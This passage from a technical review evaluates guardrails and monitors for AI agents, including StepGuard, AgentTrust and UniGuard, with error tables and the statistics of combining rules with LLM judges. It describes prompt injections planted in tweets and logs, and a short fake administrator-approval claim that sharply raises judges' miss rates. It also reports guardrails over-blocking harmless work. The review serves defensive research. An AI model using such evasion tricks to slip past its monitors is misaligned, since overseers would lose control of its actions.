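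ω = 1 + λ × max(accuracy on harmful cases − accuracy on harmless cases, 0),

and for harmful cases the two accuracies swap places. StepGuard uses λ = 2, so a model that is 20 percentage points less accurate on harmless cases gives them a weight of about 1.4. The weight shrinks as the gap closes.

| Training | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 30.7% | 8.9% |
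| Then standard GRPO | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Then Balance-GRPO | 21.6% | 13.6% |
| Then GRPO with extra harmless cases | 15.5% | 23.8% |
| Then GRPO with fixed extra weight on harmless cases | 14.6% | 22.5% |

All four versions with a second stage flagged fewer harmless cases than the first stage alone, but missed more harmful ones. Compared with standard GRPO, Balance-GRPO reduced wrong flags by 3.1 percentage points but increased misses by 1.9 points, so it mostly traded one error for the other. The tradeoff looked better with an agent in the loop, where the share of harmless tasks completed on AgentDojo rose from 85.3% to 90.7% and the attack success rate rose by only 0.3 points.

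*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff in a guardrail that can send plans back for revision. Before training, the model tended to reject partly unsafe plans outright. After training, it sent plans back more often, which allowed users to complete more of their tasks but often let more attacks succeed.

### StepGuard with an agent in the loop

StepGuard's developers then placed several classifiers in front of the same agent. Flagged calls did not run, and the agent received a request to reconsider. The comparison included TS-Guard, an earlier single-call classifier from *ToolSafe* (2026), and ShieldAgent, another classifier trained on agent behaviour. One of the test sets was AgentDyn, which has longer tasks than AgentDojo and includes outside instructions that the agent is supposed to follow.

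| Guardrail | AgentDojo: tasks / attacks | AgentDyn: tasks / attacks | AgentHarm: tasks / harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% / 25.1% | 73.3% / 21.2% | 70.9% / 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 93.0% / 12.3% | 70.0% / 15.7% | 67.3% / 14.0 |
| TS-Guard | 92.8% / 6.2% | 70.0% / 13.8% | 58.4% / 5.4 |
| ShieldAgent | 85.3% / 18.1% | 70.0% / 20.0% | 18.7% / 1.3 |
| StepGuard | 90.7% / 1.2% | 66.7% / 9.3% | 52.8% / 3.4 |

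"Attacks" is the share of attacks that succeeded, and "tasks" is the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed. AgentHarm's harm score measures how far the agent got with malicious requests.

Averaged over AgentDojo and AgentDyn, StepGuard reduced successful attacks by 77.3% and task completion by 2.8 percentage points. Task completion rose slightly on AgentDojo but fell by 6.6 points on AgentDyn. On AgentHarm, StepGuard prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the harmless tasks it could otherwise complete. AgentHarm's harmless tasks resemble its malicious ones, so a classifier that reacts to the topic or the tools will block both.

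Checking a call took 0.6 seconds, which is far longer than a rule that runs in microseconds but only about 7% of the total task time on AgentDojo.

StepGuard also classified 100 human-labeled sessions from an Nvidia dataset not used in its training. It flagged 88% of the 50 unsafe sessions and 24% of the 50 safe ones. Half of the safe sessions contained an attack that did no harm, which makes them harder to classify than ordinary sessions. If both rates held in use and 2% of sessions were unsafe, only about 7% of StepGuard's flags would be correct.

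### The 575 errors

StepGuard's developers examined all 575 of its errors on five test sets and assigned each to one main cause. The examples in this table are invented.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong blocks** | **307** | |
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 (43.6%) | Deleting logs that the firm lets its engineers delete |
| Suspicious input handled safely | 79 (25.7%) | A log contains a planted command, which the agent ignores |
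| Poor work mistaken for a danger | 64 (20.8%) | Listing the same folder three times |
| Authorised external action | 10 (3.3%) | Emailing a contractor at the user's request |
| Broad but authorised scope | 5 (1.6%) | Clearing old logs from every server, as requested |
| Other | 15 (4.9%) | |
| **Missed harms** | **268** | |
| Missed malicious intent | 53 (19.8%) | Deleting logs for a user who wants to hide a theft |
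| Misread tool effects or malicious tool use | 47 (17.5%) | Running a "compress" tool that also deletes the originals |
| Authorisation or privacy violation | 47 (17.5%) | Sending customers' addresses to the whole company |
| Harm spread over several steps | 47 (17.5%) | Reading a password, then including it in a public report |
| Prompt injection that depends on context | 44 (16.4%) | Obeying a planted note that looks like a maintenance instruction |
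| Harmful misinformation or content | 18 (6.7%) | Telling colleagues that a backup exists when it doesn't |
| Other | 12 (4.5%) | |

The largest group of wrong blocks resembles those caused by the overly broad rules in the previous section. The classifier appears to have reacted to the kind of tool rather than to what the call would do, even though StepGen had supplied harmless sessions to prevent this. More training examples with explicit authorisation might help, as StepGuard's developers suggest, but only if the deployed guardrail also receives evidence of authorisation.

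In one case of excessive suspicion, StepGuard wrongly blocked an agent that had been asked to find recent tweets about the Oscars. One tweet contained an instruction to fetch smart-lock records and email them to a stranger. The agent only quoted the tweet to the user, but StepGuard judged the session unsafe because it treated repeating the instruction as helping to carry it out.

StepGuard made the opposite mistake when a user asked an agent to find some code and submit it as "Simon Thompson" for a university module. The agent did so, and StepGuard did not flag it because there was no planted instruction, leaked data or damage to a system. StepGuard's developers conclude that it is better at detecting security problems than breaches of an institution's rules, such as cheating.

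Three types account for 90% of the wrong blocks, while no type accounts for more than a fifth of the misses. One change to the training data could therefore remove many wrong blocks, but the misses probably need several remedies. Some of the misses involve authorisation, which is also a problem in Claude Code's auto mode, where the classifier sometimes treats a user's consent as covering more than the user agreed to.

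These percentages are shares of StepGuard's errors, so they do not mean, for example, that it blocks 43.6% of harmless deletions. They also depend on the test sets. StepGuard's accuracy on each set suggests that about half of the errors came from ATBench, a collection of simulated agent sessions, and that nearly three-quarters came from finished sessions rather than pending calls.

### From chat text to agent sessions

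A classifier can do well on cases like those it was trained on and badly on others. *AgentDoG* tested the effect of distribution shift by giving agent sessions to classifiers built for chat. The sessions came from R-Judge and an early version of ATBench, which had 500 sessions, half of them unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe sessions caught, R-Judge | Unsafe sessions caught, ATBench | Safe sessions flagged, ATBench |
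|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B (chat classifier) | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard (chat classifier) | 5.5% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (chat classifier) | 46.4% | 6.8% | 0% |
| PolyGuard (chat classifier) | 87.9% | 87.6% | 40% |
| QwQ-32B (general model) | 83.9% | 28.0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 97.0% | 97.6% | 18% |
| AgentDoG 4B (trained on agent sessions) | 98.0% | 95.6% | 10% |

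The last column is calculated from the reported precision and the equal numbers of safe and unsafe sessions. Most of the chat classifiers allowed nearly everything on ATBench, but the strongest general models did much better. PolyGuard was an exception. It caught far more unsafe sessions than QwQ-32B but also flagged two-fifths of the safe ones.

AgentDoG suggests two reasons for the gap: general models are better at following a new definition of what to flag, and the chat classifiers had not been trained on agent sessions. The experiment doesn't separate these reasons, and the way it tested ShieldGemma adds a third. ShieldGemma can take at most 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text), which is too few for many sessions, so it was given one exchange at a time. The test then counted only its verdicts on exchanges between the user and the agent. If the agent obeyed an instruction planted in a tool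 result, the relevant exchange did not count. ShieldGemma's recall of less than 10% therefore partly reflects the test procedure.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) reports a similar gap for Llama Guard 3. On 60 tool calls that Ray selected and labelled, the classifier missed 15% of the violations and blocked 9% of the harmless calls. On AgentDojo, it missed 46% of the attackers' goals and blocked 10% of the users' tasks.

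The second figure comes from only 35 attackers' goals, so given sampling error alone, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 62%. The two sets also differ in form. Ray's AgentDojo test used short instructions without calls or history. Some of the attackers' goals would be harmless if the user had asked for them, and a classifier that receives only the instruction cannot tell who wrote it.

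### Why misses can triple while wrong blocks stay the same

Ray uses a standard result from statistics to describe the best that any guardrail can do. Let x be everything the guardrail receives before a call runs. The likelihood ratio is

L(x) = P(x if the call is harmful) / P(x if the call is harmless).

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the policy with the lowest false-positive rate for any tolerated miss rate β blocks when L(x) is above some cutoff and chooses at random when L(x) equals the cutoff. Ray writes this lowest rate as roc(β). Changing the cutoff moves the guardrail along the curve roc(β), and no new model, combination of models or added rule can get below the curve using the same information.

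Ray illustrates this with simulated scores. Scores for harmless calls follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for harmful calls follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2.5. A threshold of about 1.22 misses 10% of the harmful calls and blocks 11% of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to miss only 5% of the harmful calls would block 20% of the harmless ones.

Suppose the harmful calls change and their mean score falls to 1.4, while the harmless calls stay the same. The old threshold still blocks 11% of the harmless calls but misses 43% of the harmful ones. This is roughly what happened to Llama Guard 3. Getting back to 10% misses would mean blocking 45% of the harmless calls, so in this example a new threshold cannot restore the earlier performance. A monitor that tracked only the share of blocked calls would show little change, because most calls are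 harmless.

More information can improve the curve. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same call and the same instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool result in the other, which made the second call unauthorised. A judge that receives only the call can only guess which is which. When Ray included the source of the instruction, a judge with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs and tied in 6. Smaller judges made little or no use of the same information. One with 3 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in only 15 pairs and tied in the rest, and one with half a billion tied in all of them.

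### Which causes of shift retraining addresses

Developers usually respond to shift by training the classifier on examples of the new kind. How well this works depends on what has changed.

**Text instead of actions.** Retraining helps most when a classifier has not been trained on agent sessions. Training on such sessions raised the accuracy of AgentDoG's base model from 61.6% to 92.8% on the 500 ATBench sessions, but the same procedure had generated both the training and test sessions. StepGuard tested AgentDoG on a later version of ATBench with 1,000 sessions and measured an accuracy of 61.9%, only 4.9 points above the base model. The two versions may differ in difficulty, but the large gain did not carry over to the later one.

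Even a change in input format can cancel the benefit of training. AgentDoG, which was trained to judge finished sessions, was 53.7% accurate on single pending calls from AgentDojo, compared with 86.6% for its base model. Qwen3Guard was 71.1% accurate on the same calls but flagged none of the harmful ones.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tried to train a classifier that would work across formats. They took 1,000 cases, kept the original prompt or reply, and had a language model rewrite each one as a conversation, a single-agent session and a multi-agent session. They then trained the classifier to represent different versions of the same case similarly. They compared the resulting model, UniGuard, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, with specialised classifiers on three benchmarks. These were ATBench and two that require applying a written policy, PolicyGuardBench (which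 contains agent sessions) and DynaBench.

| Classifier | Trained mainly on | ATBench F1 | PolicyGuardBench F1 | DynaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (UniGuard's base model) | Chat | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agent sessions | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Agent sessions with policies | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| UniGuard 0.6B | All five formats | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |

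AgentDoG and PolicyGuard each led this group on the kind of test it was built for. UniGuard led only on DynaBench, but it didn't score very low on any test. Without the training step that matches different versions of a case, its F1 on ATBench fell to 42.6%. Leaving out the single-agent sessions reduced it to 62.4%, while using a base model with 8 billion parameters raised it only to 66.8%. The variety of the training data and how the model used it therefore mattered more than the model's size. On eight chat tests, UniGuard's F1 fell by an average of only 0.35 points.

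However, if half the sessions in Pham and colleagues' version of ATBench are unsafe, as in the first version, a guardrail that flagged every session would score 66.7%. UniGuard's 66.4% would then show that it no longer allows nearly everything, but not that it can tell safe sessions from unsafe ones.

The standard prompts for chat classifiers use a different definition of harm from the one an agent guardrail needs. With these prompts, Llama Guard assesses only the last message, and ShieldGemma checks whether the user's question breaks a content policy. "Safe" can therefore be the correct output even when the agent has deleted something without permission.

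The chat classifiers can also do better. On calls from AgentHarm, where the user's request is openly malicious, Llama Guard 3 was 82.2% accurate and StepGuard 73.8%. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful intent to StepGuard's training data raised its accuracy by 8.3 points and lowered its F1 on AgentDojo calls by only 0.2 points.

Retraining can thus teach a classifier a new definition, but may not help it apply others. Pham and colleagues added policies from PolicyGuardBench's training data to UniGuard's. F1 rose by 5.5 points on PolicyGuardBench, but by only 0.4 on DynaBench, which uses other policies, and by 0.1 on ATBench. A company with its own rules about log files would probably need its own training examples, or a model that can apply a policy it receives with the tool call.

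The evidence that training helps classifiers handle long inputs is weak. AgentDoG and UniGuard both trained on multi-step sessions, but neither project tested the same cases at different lengths, so their gains can't be credited to better handling of long inputs. UniGuard's longest training example had 6,983 tokens, and a day's work by a coding agent can be much longer. Retraining alone also does not remove a limit such as ShieldGemma's 8,192 tokens, and splitting a session to fit can separate an action from the message that explains it.

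**Unfamiliar tools.** Retrained classifiers handle new tools fairly well, at least in simulation. AgentDoG's gain on the first version of ATBench was on tools absent from its training data. StepGuard repeated its first training stage without any session containing a tool whose description closely resembled one in the tests. Average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 79.2% with the full data, so familiarity with the test tools does not explain StepGuard's results.

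TS-Guard faced a harder test because AgentDojo's tool descriptions differed from those in its training data. *ToolSafe* reports that no pair had a similarity above 0.67, where identical descriptions score 1. In tests by StepGuard's developers, TS-Guard still classified 91.7% of AgentDojo calls correctly.

In these tests the classifier receives a description of each tool, which may be enough when the description is accurate. The description won't help if it leaves out something the tool does, and StepGuard's 47 misses involving tool effects or malicious tools show that this problem remains after training. Pham and colleagues do not claim that UniGuard works on entirely new tools, policies or subject areas.

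Developers often use a classifier's confidence to decide which cases need a person, but a threshold tuned on one dataset can refer far more cases than intended on another. Pham and colleagues chose a threshold at which UniGuard would decide at least 80% of their development cases itself, then used it on the three new test sets. Without special training to make its confidence match its accuracy, UniGuard decided only 34% to 42% of the cases. With that training, which penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence, it decided 73% to 78%.

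After this improvement, UniGuard decided more of the difficult cases itself, so its F1 on decided cases in ATBench fell from 87.5% to 75.0%. The better-calibrated version saves reviewers a great deal of work, but its automatic verdicts are less reliable.

A developer can also choose a new threshold without retraining, provided that there are labelled harmful cases from the new setting. Ray uses a method that guarantees a limit on misses. Given n harmful examples, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the threshold is the score in position

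k = (n + 1) × δ / H, rounded down,

where δ is the tolerated share of unsafe sessions and H is the number of steps in a session. If k is 0, the guardrail has to block everything. For single calls and a 5% limit, this means at least 19 harmful examples. For sessions of 20 steps, it means at least 399.

Ray tested the method on 23 judges with AgentDojo's 35 attacker goals, using half of the goals at a time to set the threshold. At a 5% limit, all 23 judges blocked everything, because the method needs at least 19 goals for that limit and half of 35 is fewer. At 10%, a judge based on Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of the attacker goals but blocked 78% of the users' tasks.

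The guarantee holds only if the harmful calls in deployment resemble those in the calibration set, and an attacker has an incentive to make them different. Ray added a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action and left the judges' thresholds unchanged. Miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges, including from 23% to 80% for the Gemma judge. The changes for the other three, including two Claude models, were small enough to be due to chance. Even if a developer trains a judge on this phrase, an attacker can look for another.

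A guardrail can also cause shift, because an agent tries something else when its call is blocked. Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo sessions with and without a 3-billion-parameter judge. The judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and the task completion rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without the judge, yet the judge blocked 85% of calls and the completion rate fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

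The Gemma judge had looked more promising on fixed examples, where its AUROC was 0.813. Ray tried three thresholds in live banking and Slack sessions, and none reduced attacks by more than chance could explain. Ray also ran each of 389 sessions with and without the 3-billion-parameter judge. The attack succeeded only without the judge in 34 pairs and only with it in 5, after a block had led the agent to take different actions.

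## The case for combining the two, and what happens to the errors

Combining rules with a learned classifier makes sense if the two tend to fail on different actions. Classifiers can often recognise harms that depend on what a text means, and attackers can't use persuasion to change what a rule allows. *NEXUS* (2026), which describes a hybrid monitor for agents' plans, argues that rules keep enforcing permissions and budgets on any input, while inspecting each step's arguments finds passwords and private data that broad rules miss.

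This division of labour has some support from tests of AgentTrust, a guardrail for agents that run shell commands, manage cloud servers and install software. Yang (2026), in the later of two papers titled *AgentTrust*, separates dangers visible in a command's text, such as deleting a whole disk, from dangers that depend on purpose or destination. Sending data to an outside server, for example, can be routine monitoring or theft.

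On 630 actions of the kinds the rules were written for, the rules were right 95.4% of the time and the best of five LLM judges 91.0%. On 189 less familiar actions, the rules' accuracy fell to 48.1%, while the best judge was right 85.2% of the time. Yang then wrote extra rules for cloud servers and related tools, which raised the rules' accuracy to 56.1%. But their accuracy did not change on databases (29%), software packages (50%) or monitoring tools (59%), where the judge's accuracy was 86%, 80% and 78%.

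### How merging changes the two error rates

Suppose the rules miss a share m₁ of harmful actions and wrongly block a share f₁ of harmless ones, and the classifier's rates are m₂ and f₂. If either part can block, a harmful action gets through only when both parts miss it. When the errors are independent,

misses = m₁ × m₂

wrong blocks = f₁ + f₂ − f₁ × f₂.

Misses multiply, and wrong blocks nearly add up, because the product f₁ × f₂ is usually tiny. If the guardrail blocks only when both parts agree, the reverse holds:

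misses = m₁ + m₂ − m₁ × m₂

wrong blocks = f₁ × f₂.

Suppose a rule-based guardrail and a learned one each miss 10% of harmful actions and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Blocking an action when either guardrail flags it gives 1% misses and 9.75% wrong blocks. Blocking only when both flag it gives 19% misses and 0.25% wrong blocks.

How the two parts are combined matters more when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls are harmful. One part alone would catch 9 of them and stop about 500 harmless calls. Blocking a call when either part flags it would catch 9.9 on average and stop about 974 harmless calls, which is less than one extra catch for about 475 extra wrong blocks. Blocking only when both parts flag a call would catch 8.1 on average and stop about 25 harmless calls.

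When either part can block, the combination makes at least as many wrong blocks as the part that makes more of them, whether or not their errors are independent. If the pattern rules and the LLM judge that Felicia and colleagues tested were combined this way, the hybrid would flag at least 77.8% of clean sessions, the rate for the rules alone. Requiring both to agree would lower this to the judge's 5.6% or less, but the hybrid would then catch at most as many harmful sessions as the rules do.

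Designers who worry about attackers often let either the rules or the model block an action. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns agents that improve themselves, recommends that a mechanical rejection override a model's approval and never the reverse. An attacker who fools the model then still has to get past the rules. But the model can't correct a rule that is too broad.

### What correlated errors do

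Two parts of a guardrail can miss the same actions more often than chance would predict. The correlation φ measures this on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that both parts miss exactly the same actions. The share that both miss is

m₁ × m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

The same formula, with f in place of m, gives the share of harmless actions that both parts wrongly block. Medical researchers make the same correction for correlated errors when they combine tests. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of a disease in sheep, adds a term for this correlation to the formulas for combining a blood test with a test of faeces.

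The table applies the formula to the example above, with the same φ for both kinds of error.

| Correlation | Either can block: misses | Either can block: wrong blocks | Both must agree: misses | Both must agree: wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 | 1.0% | 9.75% | 19.0% | 0.25% |
| φ = 0.4 | 4.6% | 7.85% | 15.4% | 2.15% |
| φ = 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Combining a rule-based guardrail with a learned one helps less when their errors are positively correlated. If either can block an action, a correlation of φ = 0.4 leaves more than four times as many misses as independent errors would. At φ = 1, the second guardrail catches nothing that the first misses.

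Errors can be correlated even if separate teams build the two guardrails, because some actions are harder to judge than others. Suppose half of the harmful actions are obvious and both guardrails catch all of them, while each guardrail misses 20% of the subtle half. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors on the subtle actions are independent, 2% of all harmful actions get past both guardrails, twice the 1% expected from multiplying the overall miss rates.

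Correlation can also be negative. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of two coronavirus tests, one for the virus and one for antibodies. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, by which time the virus may have gone, so one test tends to detect infections that the other misses. Advocates of hybrids hope that rules and classifiers will also catch each other's misses. In the example above, a φ of only −0.11 would eliminate joint misses.

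### Calling the classifier only for unclear cases

The alternative is a cascade, like the hybrid on the log server. In an example from *HASTE* (2026), rules block explicitly prohibited operations, such as switching off a protection, and allow read-only and routine ones. A language model reviews everything else and is instructed to judge each action by its effects, not by the user's stated intent.

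The first check can also be a model. In *SafeHarness* (2026), an LLM judge labels a tool call "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". Only uncertain calls go to a further prompt, which checks whether the user's request or a planted instruction caused the call. Claude Code's auto mode also uses a two-stage classifier.

The error rates of this design depend on how the rules sort the actions:

misses = (share of harmful actions that the rules allow) + (share they refer) × (classifier's miss rate on those)

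wrong blocks = (share of harmless actions that the rules block) + (share they refer) × (classifier's false-positive rate on those).

Suppose the rules block 75% of harmful actions, allow 5%, and refer the other 20% to the classifier, which misses a tenth of those. The hybrid then misses 7% of harmful actions. A perfect classifier would only reduce this to 5%, because it never receives the harmful actions that the rules allow. If the rules also block 1% of harmless actions and refer 10%, and the classifier blocks 8% of those referred, the hybrid wrongly blocks 1.8% of harmless actions.

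This design can therefore keep both error rates fairly low and call the classifier for only a small share of actions, if the rules are seldom wrong when they decide alone. The classifier's error rates have to be measured on the cases the rules refer to it, which are probably harder than average.

### AgentTrust's 170 rules and its judge

AgentTrust shows what happens when either the rules or the learned guardrail can block an action. *AgentTrust* (Yang, May 2026) describes the first version, which has 170 rules. Each lists the types of action it covers, a text pattern, a risk level and a verdict. One rule blocks commands that download a script and run it immediately, and another warns when an agent reads a file of secrets. Before matching, a program rewrites disguised shell commands in plain form, for example when an attacker stores the delete command in a variable and then calls the variable.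 If several rules match, the most severe verdict applies, and if none match, the action runs.

AgentTrust has four verdicts: allow, warn, review and block. A warning lets the action run, while a review holds it for a person to check. Yang counts any verdict except "allow" on a safe action as a false positive, so a needless warning counts the same as a needless block. A miss is a dangerous action that gets "allow" or "warn".

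The judge is DeepSeek-V3, a general language model released in December 2024. Its prompt covers exposed data, effects on the system, risks to credentials, actions beyond the task and whether the effects can be undone. In the hybrid Yang tested, a block from the rules is final. For every other action, the program also gets a verdict from DeepSeek-V3 and uses the more severe of the two.

Yang tested the rules, the hybrid and three other guardrails on a set of 300 scenarios (129 dangerous) and a second set of 630 (344 dangerous).

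| Guardrail | 300 scenarios: accuracy | Wrong blocks | Misses | 630 scenarios: accuracy | Wrong blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 50 text patterns | 49.3% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 37.9% | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 44.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 55.1% | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 judge alone | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 85.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
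| AgentTrust, rules and judge | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 90.5% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Adding the judge cut misses from 5.4% to 0.8% on the smaller set and from 6.4% to 0.3% on the larger one. Wrong blocks roughly quadrupled on the smaller set and more than doubled on the larger.

These changes are close to what the formulas predict, assuming that the judge behaves the same way alone and in the hybrid:

| | Predicted if independent | Observed |
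|---|---|---|
| Misses, 300 scenarios | 0.1% (0.2 scenarios) | 0.8% (1 scenario) |
| Wrong blocks, 300 scenarios | 9.6% (12.8 scenarios) | 9.0% (12 scenarios) |
| Misses, 630 scenarios | 0.1% (0.4 scenarios) | 0.3% (1 scenario) |
| Wrong blocks, 630 scenarios | 5.3% (9.9 scenarios) | 4.8% (9 scenarios) |

On the smaller set, the rules missed 7 of the 129 dangerous actions, the judge missed 3, and both missed the same one. That single scenario puts the joint miss rate at 0.8%, against the 0.1% predicted for independent errors, so the gap is not strong evidence that the rules and the judge have the same blind spots. If the misses had fallen at random, the chance of at least one overlap would have been about 16%, and on the larger set about 33%. The results are compatible with independent errors, and also with a fair amount of correlation.

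### Why accuracy fell

Yang attributes the hybrid's lower accuracy to safe actions outnumbering dangerous ones in both sets. That can't be right for the larger set, which has 188 safe actions and 344 dangerous ones.

The percentages suggest a different cause. On the smaller set, the hybrid gave 21 more incorrect verdicts than the rules alone. It made nine more wrong blocks but six fewer misses, which leaves 18 additional errors of other kinds. At least 12 of these must be actions that should have received "warn" but that the judge escalated to "review" or "block". The rest could be dangerous actions that the hybrid sent to a person instead of blocking. On the larger set, the hybrid made 47 more errors of these other kinds but only five more wrong blocks.

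Neither error rate includes actions that deserved only a warning. Users would still notice when the guardrail stopped those actions, so the 9.0% and 4.8% understate how much the hybrid would interrupt ordinary work.

Many of the judge's wrong blocks came from missing context. It warned about or blocked routine commands such as copying files to a staging server, where developers test software before release, or updating a system component that no customer uses. Yang calls this reasonable caution from a model that did not know the project's policy or which servers were live, and suggests adding this information to the prompt. If that worked, it would reduce wrong blocks without changing the merge.

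### What the other guardrails show

The list of 50 patterns never stopped a safe action but missed more than 85% of the dangerous ones. The 847 patterns that Felicia and colleagues tested had the opposite problem, so a rule set doesn't automatically have a low false-positive rate. The choice of patterns, and of the harmless cases used to check them, probably matters more than the mechanism.

NeMo Guardrails is an Nvidia toolkit that runs programmable checks on a model's inputs, outputs and actions (*guardscope*, 2026). Yang adapted its check on chat messages and had DeepSeek-V3 decide whether each action was safe. The adapted check stopped nearly everything, including 96.2% of safe actions, such as a command that only lists changed files. Yang attributes this to a design meant for chatbots, where an occasional mistaken refusal does little harm. But the same model wrongly stopped only 7.5%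 of safe actions when Yang prompted it directly. The difference shows how much the prompt and its surrounding software can matter, so the 96.2% figure is weak evidence about NeMo Guardrails in general.

The judge also made AgentTrust much slower. On the smaller set, the median check took 1.7 milliseconds with rules alone and about 1.5 seconds with the judge. On the larger set, the hybrid's median was 8.6 milliseconds, because most of the scenarios were dangerous and the rules blocked them without calling the judge. An agent doing ordinary work would rarely make calls that the rules block, so nearly every call would wait for the judge.

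### The design in the algorithm and the design in the test

The algorithm in Yang's May paper differs from the hybrid it tested. In the algorithm, AgentTrust calls the judge only if the rules return "review", or if they return "warn" and no earlier actions in the session suggest a multi-step attack. The tested hybrid called the judge on everything the rules did not block, including actions they allowed. The 9.0% and 0.8% therefore come from a guardrail in which either the rules or the judge can block an action, not from the more selective algorithm.

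Yang piloted the selective version on the 300 scenarios, consulting the judge only when the rules returned "warn" or "review". It kept about 80% of the reduction in misses, with about 30% of the increase in wrong blocks. That would mean roughly 1.7% misses and 4.3% wrong blocks.

The second figure does not fit Yang's definition of a wrong block. A safe action that the rules mark "warn" or "review" already counts as a wrong block, so a more severe verdict from the judge can't add another. The pilot should therefore have added no wrong blocks. Yang may have counted only hard blocks or merged the verdicts differently, but the paper gives no details. The pilot justifies testing selective consultation properly, but its percentages are not reliable estimates.

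The study has other limits. One person built AgentTrust, wrote the guidelines for labelling the smaller set and assigned its labels. Yang wrote the larger set after freezing the rules, but added a rule whenever a scenario exposed a gap and kept that scenario in the test. The 6.4% miss rate therefore comes from rules already repaired for some of the test cases, and they would probably miss a larger share of new actions. Both sets consist of separate actions, so they could not test AgentTrust's seven patterns for attacks that develop over several calls. DeepSeek-V3 is also two years old, and newer judges may be better at recognising routine work.

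### Newer judges and unfamiliar actions

Yang's June version uses newer judges and accepts an escalation only if the judge's stated confidence exceeds a threshold. On the 630 scenarios, adding Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge reduced misses from 6.1% to 0.9%, left wrong blocks at 2.1%, and raised accuracy from 95.4% to 98.3%.

This is much better than the May hybrid. The formulas still apply, but the confidence threshold appears to have removed the wrong blocks the judge added while keeping most of its catches. But Yang set the thresholds by hand, and they differ between model providers. The 98.3% is also the best of several settings, and a developer choosing a threshold without knowing the results might do worse.

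On the 189 less familiar actions, the hybrid was about 78% accurate, compared with about 85% for the judge alone. The rules wrongly flagged 22.4% of the safe actions, and the judge could not undo those flags because the design only lets it make verdicts stricter. Yang's solution is to rely mainly on the judge when actions are unlike those the rules were written for. Yang knew which test set was unfamiliar, but a guardrail in use would have to detect this, and a mistake would leave it relying on whichever part is weaker.

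### Testing whether the errors are independent

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) measured how often two parts miss the same action. The test ran a slightly larger set of 174 rules and four judges on 560 dangerous actions, mostly from the two earlier AgentTrust sets. Each judge received only the action. The table shows two of the pairs, with a referral to a person counted as a catch.

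| Pair | Misses alone | Joint misses if independent | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The median φ was 0.002 for the four pairs of rules and a judge, and 0.342 for the six pairs of judges. Yang also converts joint misses into an equivalent number of independent layers,

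n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates).

The Haiku and Opus judges together were worth 1.32 layers, and the rules with Opus were worth 2.06. Adding a second judge to Opus therefore helped much less in reducing misses than adding the rules did.

Judges from different companies did little better. Pairing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a newer DeepSeek model gave 1.26 layers when referrals to a person counted as misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

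The result for rules and judges is encouraging but doesn't prove that their errors are independent. Yang set limits in advance for how much association would count as negligible, but the data were too sparse to show that any pair stayed within them. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the 90% confidence interval for the odds ratio, which is 1 when errors are independent, runs from 0.31 to 10.02.

Results on another team's collection of risky shell scripts were less favourable. The rules missed 431 of 558 scripts and the judges missed between 336 and 407. The errors of the rule and judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, mostly because the same scripts were difficult for both. None of the collections included an attacker who adapted to the guardrail. Someone who knew the rules could write a command that matched none of them and add text to mislead the judge, so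 that both would miss it even if their errors had been independent before.

Adding rules to a judge doesn't guarantee a large benefit, even if their errors are independent. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions among the 189 unfamiliar ones, so they would still let through about half of the dangerous actions the judge missed.

Improving one part may not improve the combination, even if that part does clearly better when measured alone. When Yang added the extra cloud rules, the miss rate of the rules alone fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, with referrals counted as misses. But when combined with any three of the judges, the improved rules caught no more than the original rules did with the same judges, because those judges already caught the actions that the extra rules caught.

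Testing the parts separately can also mislead in the other direction. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) predicted from separate measurements that a full set of layered chatbot safeguards would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

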